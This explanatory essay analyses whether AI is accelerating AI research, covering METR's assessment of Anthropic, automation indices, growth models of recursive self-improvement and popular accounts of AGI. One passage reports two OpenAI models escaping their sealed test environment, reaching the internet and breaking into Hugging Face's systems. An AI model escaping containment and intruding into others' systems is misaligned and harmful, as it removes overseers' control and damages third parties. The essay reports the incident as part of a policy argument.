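The index could overstate real progress because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI has been improving fastest. The speed-up is also measured against Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, and METR lists reasons to think that growth was unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 20 percent higher, the speed-up would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

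METR may also have credited AI with progress that had other causes. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and the added revenue can pay for more researchers and experiments.

There are also reasons to think METR's estimate is too low. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and an average over the whole year would partly hide the rise. METR also found that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Two models with similar scores may differ greatly in usefulness if one can work through the night without getting stuck.

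### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, for which the company used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading. People supervise this work. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

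The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be much larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads mostly routine projects. Leading mostly routine projects would also explain why METR finds no highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, even though Claude leads a quarter of the work.

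OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The outlet Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern milestone, like Anthropic's index, describes what AI can do in the research process, but an outsider couldn't work out from either how much sooner the next model will arrive.

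The amount of code shipped is a closer measure of output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done. Coding is only part of the job, so he doesn't claim that research output has also risen eightfold. But researchers would have little use for so much more code unless they were also running and analysing more experiments. In a simple economic model that gives coding a weight of one third in research, output rises by a factor of 2, the cube root of eight. With a weight of one half, the factor is 2.8.

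Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same thing, the true increase in code is fourfold and, with a weight of one third, output rises by a factor of only about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, people using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model, Claude Mythos 5.

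A twelvefold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in pace could both be accurate. Suppose half of a research project's time goes into human work and half into waiting for experiments and training runs. If the human work goes 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. People are also bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In its May review, METR judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff was little use as evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR's *Featured Research* describes a separate survey of 349 technical workers, who reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, though METR doubts even those figures.

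Anthropic's public estimates of its research pace rose quickly over the autumn. In an August risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). KSL reports that METR reviewed the public and private versions and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

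The doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, read its public version and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

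McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the weeks after METR's report. Anthropic gave part of its answer on 10 November, in an amendment to its IPO prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had decided it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A document about Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says Anthropic doesn't think that model met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But because the decision rests partly on expectations about future models, it doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

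### Why a doubled pace may not keep doubling

A self-sustaining loop would make progress faster and faster. One year of progress at twice the old pace could be the start of that acceleration or a single step up to a new steady pace.

Suppose superintelligence is ten years of progress away at the old pace, and that Anthropic has just made two years of that progress in one. The next table shows three ways progress could continue. In the one-off case, the pace stays at twice the old one. In the compounding case, every two years' worth of progress doubles the pace again. In the fading case, the next two years' worth raises the pace by 50 percent, the following two by 25 percent, then 12.5 percent, and so on. Each increase comes at the start of a block of two years' worth of progress, to keep the arithmetic simple.

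| Progress covered, in years at the old pace | One-off speed-up | Fading feedback | Compounding feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| 6 | 36 months | 20 months | 10.5 months |
| 8 | 48 months | 25 months | 11.3 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 31 months | 11.6 months |

The past year's progress is therefore consistent with superintelligence arriving in five years or in less than one. If the acceleration compounds, the total wait never exceeds 12 months, however much progress superintelligence requires. This is roughly why Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year in that case. The last column can't be right in its details, because the final two years' worth of progress would take only 11 days, which is shorter than Anthropic's waiting period before it uses a new model for research.

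AI progress has also sped up before for reasons other than feedback, such as the introduction of a new type of model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent speed-up makes it less likely that this was just another such invention. But a speed-up caused by AI could still be a one-off. For example, coding agents might become reliable enough for everyday use, and every researcher might adopt them over the following year. The pace would then stay at its new level unless the agents kept getting more useful. Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains from the newest model than from Mythos 5, which is some evidence that they still are, though it would be stronger if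 it didn't rely on the staff's own estimates.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues calculated in July 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The writer Ramez Naam has claimed that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

The standard growth model makes it possible to see what such a shortfall would mean. It takes two steps:

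1. Find out by what percentage effective research input rises when AI gets 1 percent better. If AI did all the research on a fixed set of chips, the answer would be about 1 percent. While people still do much of it, the answer is lower.
2. Multiply this by r, the returns to research. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

Epoch's central estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4. At that value, the first number has to be above about 0.71, meaning that a doubling in the quality or quantity of AI has to raise research input by at least 64 percent. If the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak, the product is 0.1 to 0.2, and a doubling raises research input by 5 to 10 percent.

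METR's later findings allow a rough check. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled and hardware grew as Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would rise about 30-fold in a year. With feedback as weak as Naam suggests, this would raise research input by roughly 27 to 63 percent. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it raised the pace by about 72 percent, and research input must have risen by at least that much. It probably rose by more, since each further improvement is harder to find.

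The feedback at Anthropic therefore looks somewhat stronger than Naam's factor implies. The difference isn't decisive, because at the low end of METR's range AI would be responsible for only about a 24 percent increase, which very weak feedback could explain. The check also assumes that a measure of computing efficiency can indicate how useful AI is to researchers, and that r is the same for language models as it was for image recognition.

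METR's results don't overturn the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating even if the supply of chips and human researchers stopped growing, and Anthropic's supply of both kept growing throughout the period METR studied. A company that kept adding people and hardware could double its pace even if the product of the two numbers were well below 1. METR's results should still make people less confident that the threshold is far away, particularly as AI takes over more of the work and the first number rises.

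Repeating the assessment would be the easiest way to learn more. If Anthropic's pace of progress rose from twice its old rate to four times that rate by the end of 2027, without faster growth in chips or staff, it would be hard to argue that the speed-up was a one-off. If the pace were still twice the old rate, compounding would look much less likely. Anthropic has decided to delay its next large training run, which makes the comparison harder because slower progress in early 2027 might only reflect the delay.

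### From the present pace to the interval

At a constant speed-up of 2, a transition that would take ten years at the old pace takes five. At 1.3 it takes almost eight, and at 3 a little over three. As a starting point, these figures assume that AI helps no more after AGI than it did in October 2026, which few people expect. A system that could do everything a researcher does should help more than one that mainly writes code and assists with experiments, unless a shortage of computing power holds it back.

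METR could measure only research that people direct, so its result neither supports nor refutes the 25-fold or 250-fold speed-ups in the fastest forecasts. Zvi considers the result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, but this concerns how early the speed-up arrived. AI could become useful for research earlier than a scenario predicts, and research could still go far more slowly afterwards than the scenario predicts.

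The index also can't show how close a model is to AGI or superintelligence, because it is a single score with no point marked as human level. And the assessment covers only one company. Another could be further ahead or progressing at the old pace.

### The gap between internal and released models

The latest gains came from unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that METR's assessment covered three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR also lists an unreleased model from 2022, so Anthropic was holding models back well before AI did much of the company's research.

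Zvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that its rate otherwise didn't change. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, but the internal models also show progress continuing after the jump. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

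Even if the public had access to the same model, AI companies could do more with it because they have more computing power. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, guesses that they run their systems with about 10,000 times as much as an ordinary user has. A company can set thousands of agents to work on one research problem, while a subscriber running a few agents may run out of credit in an afternoon.

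The public learned about Model 2 roughly four months after Anthropic finished training it. Four months at twice the old pace would produce eight months' worth of progress, and at ten times the old pace more than three years' worth. At that pace, a human-level stage could begin and end inside a company before anyone outside heard of the first human-level model.

METR's assessment shows that an outside group can detect an acceleration before the relevant models are public. But METR could do this only because Anthropic invited it in, and its findings, published a week after the work ended, lacked most of the best evidence. That is fast enough to be useful when progress takes months, but if each generation took only a few weeks, an 11-week assessment would describe models that the company had already replaced.

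## How popular accounts shape what the public expects

Most people will learn about AGI and superintelligence from essays, news explainers and company statements, rather than by reading METR's assessment of Anthropic or checking the assumptions behind a growth model. These popular accounts differ on whether AI will spend any time at human level, how long it would stay there and how anyone would notice. Four of them have circulated widely.

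### The ladder

*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) popularised the account in which AI advances from narrow AI to AGI and then to superintelligence. In this two-part essay on his blog, Wait But Why, Urban drew on Nick Bostrom's work. He wrote that "very shortly after" the big news story about the first human-level machine, people might share the Earth with something vastly more intelligent. He pictured intelligence as a staircase. A self-improving machine might take years to climb from the chimpanzee's step to the next one, but only hours per step once it was two steps above humans. Later it might climb four steps every second.

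Urban gives no evidence for these speeds, and a survey he cites in the same essay suggests a much slower climb. In 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked hundreds of AI experts how likely superintelligence was to follow human-level AI within a given time. The median answer was 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for 30 years. Urban guesses that the median expert would have given 50 percent for about 20 years, which roughly fits a straight line between the two answers. Yet he told Knowledge at Wharton that, according to many experts, superintelligence won't be far behind AGI. Twenty years is a long time for a government, and anyone who remembers only the staircase would expect a much shorter gap.

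Kottke's *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015) summarises the essay's scenario, in which an AI at the level of a "village idiot" improves its own intelligence until it reaches Einstein's level, then makes bigger and bigger leaps. But a person of very low ability couldn't improve a neural network, so an AI at that overall level could do it only if its research skills were far ahead of its other skills. A single scale of intelligence can't represent such an uneven system. UBS's investor page *The evolution of artificial intelligence* compares narrow AI to an infant and AGI to an adult, although a narrow chess program can beat any adult at chess.

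The main practical problem with picturing AI progress as a ladder of stages is that people may wait for news that AGI has arrived. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that they may never get a report that everybody accepts. A ministry that puts off planning until somebody announces AGI could still be waiting when superintelligence arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025) that a company's declaration of AGI would not be "an actionable event" for businesses or policymakers. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could agree, because a measured acceleration in AI research would be a much more useful warning than a company's announcement.

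### The dated scenario

Other writers give dates for the stages. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and that automated researchers could then fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. *AI 2027* describes a race between the United States and China and offers two endings. As Kalish summarizes them in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people either align AI with human values and live alongside far more capable systems, or fail and face replacement.

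Dates make a story easier to check, but readers can easily mistake one detailed story for a firm forecast. The range of the forecast behind *AI 2027* extends past 2100. If 2028 begins without superintelligence, some readers will probably decide the whole idea was wrong, even though most of that range will still lie ahead.

Opinion does seem to shift on evidence this weak. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their work after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call this strange because one product reveals little about AI's long-term path and their argument never depended on progress stalling.

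Scenarios that assign dates to events may also be better at predicting technical progress than its effects on society. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor describe its technical predictions as eerily accurate but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. A city that used such a scenario to plan for job losses would be relying on the less reliable predictions.

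### The smooth rise

Sam Altman expects no jump. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that the takeoff had already started and that progress is "one smooth curve", though it looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back. He expected that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable", and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Genewein and colleagues also see AGI as part of a series of changes, though they accept that an intelligence explosion could make those changes happen very quickly.

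Altman describes present AI tools as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, which would be a speed-up of 10 or 120 times. At 120 times, a gap between AGI and superintelligence that would otherwise take ten years to close would take a month, and progress could still follow a smooth curve. "Smooth" describes only the shape of the curve, but people who hear the word may imagine having plenty of time.

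Altman's best evidence is the recent past. In 2020, the idea that something close to AGI would exist by 2025 would have sounded absurd, but those five years felt fairly ordinary to most people. That's a fair point, but people had five years to adjust. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi doubts that they have adjusted even now, and thinks they have mostly found ways to ignore what AI can do. He adds that some changes leave nobody to adapt, because they kill people or take away what people need to survive. He also complains that Altman plans to solve the alignment problem and then distribute superintelligence widely, but doesn't explain how to solve alignment.

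*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, is more sympathetic to Altman's essay. It points out that important technologies have usually taken a while to raise productivity, but still interprets the essay as an attempt to calm people by making radical change "feel digestible".

The risk is that people discount gradual change. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, no single release seems to justify a new law, and two years of such releases could add up to an enormous change without prompting one. Altman wants society to start discussing the limits it will set on AI, the sooner the better, but he doesn't suggest what should trigger a decision.

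By mid-2026 Altman was saying that the singularity was under way. An article from the University of Sydney disputes this using Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition, in which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. It is hard to see how a singularity of that kind could be gentle, yet the same word now also refers to a period that people will hardly notice.

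### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They expect this pace even if AI keeps improving, because developers have to turn new capabilities into products, people have to learn to use those products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

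Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because an AI that improved its own design would still face these obstacles. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Someone who accepts their view will expect neither an important human-level stage nor a sudden event after it. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is normal as the question underlying all the others.

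"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will spread slowly. That argument is strong for hospitals and courts but much weaker for AI research, where the developer of the technology is also its first user. According to Business Standard, the share of Anthropic's merged code that AI wrote rose from low single digits to more than 80 percent in roughly 15 months. The wider economy could therefore adopt AI slowly while AI research itself sped up greatly. To people outside the labs, a hidden human-level stage would look like a normal technology spreading at a normal pace.

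Narayanan and Kapoor also advise policymakers to concentrate on deployment, arguing that AI's benefits and risks appear then rather than during development. According to the University of Sydney article, two OpenAI models escaped their sealed environment during an internal security test in July 2026, reached the internet and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. This incident counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice because the harm came before any release. They could reply that better isolation is the kind of external limit they favour, but someone would have to monitor the laboratories to know whether they had it.

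If Narayanan and Kapoor's view is wrong, it would lead people to give too little attention to what companies do with models before releasing them. The two accept that they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. But the policy they recommend is resilience, meaning institutions that can respond quickly to harms nobody predicted, and this would be useful however quickly AI advances.

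### Where news explainers put self-improvement

In 2026 newspapers had to explain recursive self-improvement to readers who had only just learned what AGI was, and they disagreed about which comes first. Financial Express calls self-improvement an engine and AGI a destination. It says a system that excelled at AI research could make a decade of progress in weeks and so bring AGI closer, while an AGI without access to its own code might never improve itself. Business Standard uses a similar order, describing a partial loop already running at Anthropic before reporting that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts AGI five to ten years away.

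Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reverses this. It describes AGI as a flexible kind of reasoning that AI still lacks, and a system that had it could work on its own code and go on to superintelligence. Blasting News' *RSI* (2026), an Italian explainer, also presents self-improvement as a leap beyond AGI. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* goes straight from a model that can build its own successor to the possibility of superintelligence. Under the definition in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, the two would arrive together.

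Much of this disagreement is about words. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, points out how loosely people use the term "recursive self-improvement". So Financial Express can be right that it is already entering practical use, and Business Standard can also be right that the fully autonomous version doesn't exist. The partial version comes before AGI on most definitions, because it is already in use, but nobody knows whether the fully autonomous version will too.

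Whether popular accounts place self-improvement before or after AGI affects how people interpret the news. Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress, according to the Hyperdimensional blog post *Iron Makes Iron*. A Financial Express reader could take this to mean that AGI was getting closer. Someone who had learned that self-improvement begins after AGI might decide that a laboratory had secretly built AGI, or that Anthropic was exaggerating.

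Journalists could avoid this by saying how complete the loop is. Blasting News reports three levels proposed by Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At "adequacy", AI can do the research alone, even if inefficiently. At "parity", it does the research as well as people do, and at "supremacy", it does better than people and AI working together.

The explainers also differ in how inevitable they make an explosion sound. Financial Express explains that an AI that becomes 10 percent smarter should become 10 percent faster at making itself smarter, but does not say whether the next 10 percent would be harder to find. The growth models' results depend on the answer. The Hindustan Times article expects speed limits, at least at first, and gives the example of an AI that has to negotiate for an undigitised collection of scientific papers.

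### From "AGI" to "superintelligence"

AI companies have been dropping AGI, the stage before superintelligence, from their own language. Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was "a superintelligence research company" before anything else, and he has since called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*. The same blog reports that Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement on 27 April 2026 to remove a clause that let OpenAI's board declare that it had achieved AGI and thereby cut off Microsoft's rights to its technology. The clause made an extremely valuable contract depend on a term that nobody could define. The companies replaced it with a date in 2032, which doesn't depend on anyone's assessment of a model.

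Government language has moved in the same direction. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's June warning focused on a different milestone, AI systems that can fully build their own successors, and a newsletter that month ran the headline *RSI Is the New AGI*.

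If officials talk only about present-day AI and superintelligence, the human-level stage can disappear from public discussion whether or not AI skips it. This could matter for regulation, because a rule that applied only to systems far beyond human ability might not cover a system as good as a human AI researcher. Such a system could be the one that starts the self-improvement loop.

Toner also wants to retire "AGI", but would replace it with more specific terms. She observes that people use the term mainly to predict that everything will change at some point, or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For the first purpose, she suggests naming the milestone, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as a person, and explaining why it matters. These phrases are less memorable than "AGI", but it is easier to argue about whether a company has automated its research than about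 whether it has built a general intelligence.

### What surveys and experiments can show

Opinion surveys often ask about AI in general, which makes them a poor guide to what people expect after AGI. Faster, Please! cites Pew research in which 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 percent of experts. These figures don't show when the public expects AGI, or how soon people think superintelligence would follow.

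The wording of a survey question can also hide what people are agreeing to. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, whether AI "requires regulation". Someone worried about fake videos and someone worried about an intelligence explosion could both answer 7, so politicians couldn't use the answer as evidence of support for a limit on self-improvement.

Expert predictions of when AGI will arrive depend on which experts are surveyed. Urban cites a survey that the author James Barrat conducted at an AGI conference, in which 42 percent of respondents expected AGI by 2030 and only 2 percent said it would never arrive. People who attend such a conference are presumably more likely than most to think AGI is possible.

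Researchers need an experiment to find out whether the way someone tells the story changes what people believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran one on a related question in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans through the online platform Prolific between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses, after excluding people who did badly on a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles and then answered more questions, including whether humans might become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

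Four of the groups read about language models or recommendation systems, with wording that either did or didn't make the systems sound human. For instance, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while its counterpart referred to the mechanisms behind them. The substance was the same. Human-like wording made little or no difference to people's views. A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, and their views changed substantially.

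The fifth group's results show that a single reading session can change opinions, at least for the length of a survey. But this group read different claims rather than the same claims framed differently, so the result can't separate the effect of framing from the effect of content. None of the groups compared a ladder with a smooth curve. Hou and colleagues also warn that repeated exposure over months might have effects that a single session would not reveal.

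*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The survey can show whether people changed their minds, but it can't isolate the effect of framing either, because the audience chose to attend and everyone heard the same talk. A better test would give randomly chosen groups the same facts about AI progress in each of the four forms, then ask how long they expect AI to stay near human level and which limits they would support. Asking again a month later would show whether the answers lasted.

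Without such a test, we know much more about how many people these accounts reached than about how they affected anyone's beliefs. Ryan, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted 22,000 social media shares of Urban's first part by the day the second came out. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, recommended the essays on behalf of the Future of Life Institute as "a perfect primer for the layperson", and BlueDot Impact uses Urban's essay in its AI safety courses. According to *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), whose author was clearly not persuaded by Altman's essay, nearly 600,000 people have read it.

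Even an admired essay may influence readers mostly by confirming what they already think rather than by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI strategy leads in various industries liked their framework because it matched how these leads had been thinking before the hype made them doubt themselves.

### Whether talk of self-improvement serves investors

The Miami Herald pointed out that Anthropic published its warning about self-improvement in June 2026, around the time it filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Techzine drew the cynical conclusion that the companies are speeding towards the danger themselves if their fears are justified, and that otherwise the fears serve mostly to make the technology look impressive to the public and future shareholders.

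In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) connects the intelligence explosion, which he calls one of the promises of the AI boom, to METR's assessment. He notes that Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors, and mentions Anthropic's redactions.

Salvaggio also argues, on technical grounds that don't depend on anyone's motives, that progress on tasks with checkable answers needn't carry over to everything else that self-improvement requires. He compares a closed loop to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which produces a howl instead of music. As evidence he cites a 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had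 plainly failed.

That experiment is a good reason to doubt that AI could already run a research programme alone. The microphone comparison is less convincing, because feedback turns into noise when nothing filters it, whereas a company can test each change and discard the ones that make its models worse. People at Anthropic also still direct the research, so the loop METR measured was not fully automated.

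The usual reply to the argument about motives is that people with nothing to sell hold similar views. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, when there were no AI companies to invest in. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Toner and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who work outside the laboratories, also take the possibility seriously. The Hindustan Times article raises the suspicion that a market leader would like its rivals to slow down, but concludes that Anthropic's leaders are sincere because they have worried about uncontrolled AI for years. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June warning.

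This reply shows that the companies didn't invent the idea. It is weaker evidence that the idea is correct, because many of the outsiders read the same papers and know the same people, so their agreement isn't fully independent. Outsiders also don't all agree. Naam thinks the loop is far too weak to sustain itself, and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain said in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that anyone with a firm timetable seems "deluded or selling something". He also acknowledges that some of the most aggressive guesses about AI from 10 or 15 years ago have come true.

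Commercial motives can favour either frightening or reassuring accounts of self-improvement, because fear might attract investors but might also bring regulation. thezvi thought that Altman's reassuring essay amounted to a request not to regulate him. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional, calls the debate about self-improvement "unfocused, extreme, and dramatically oversimplified" and worries that it will lead to bans on useful research. If both kinds of account can benefit an AI company, we learn little about whether a claim is true from knowing that a company benefits from it.

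A company's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its figures. In an internal survey of 130 Anthropic employees, according to Business Standard, the typical respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, which Anthropic thinks is probably too high. The company also used its own models to judge how much of its research AI leads. Investors and the public have good reason to discount such figures, but less reason to discount Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, because a company that only wanted to look impressive would gain little from the delay.
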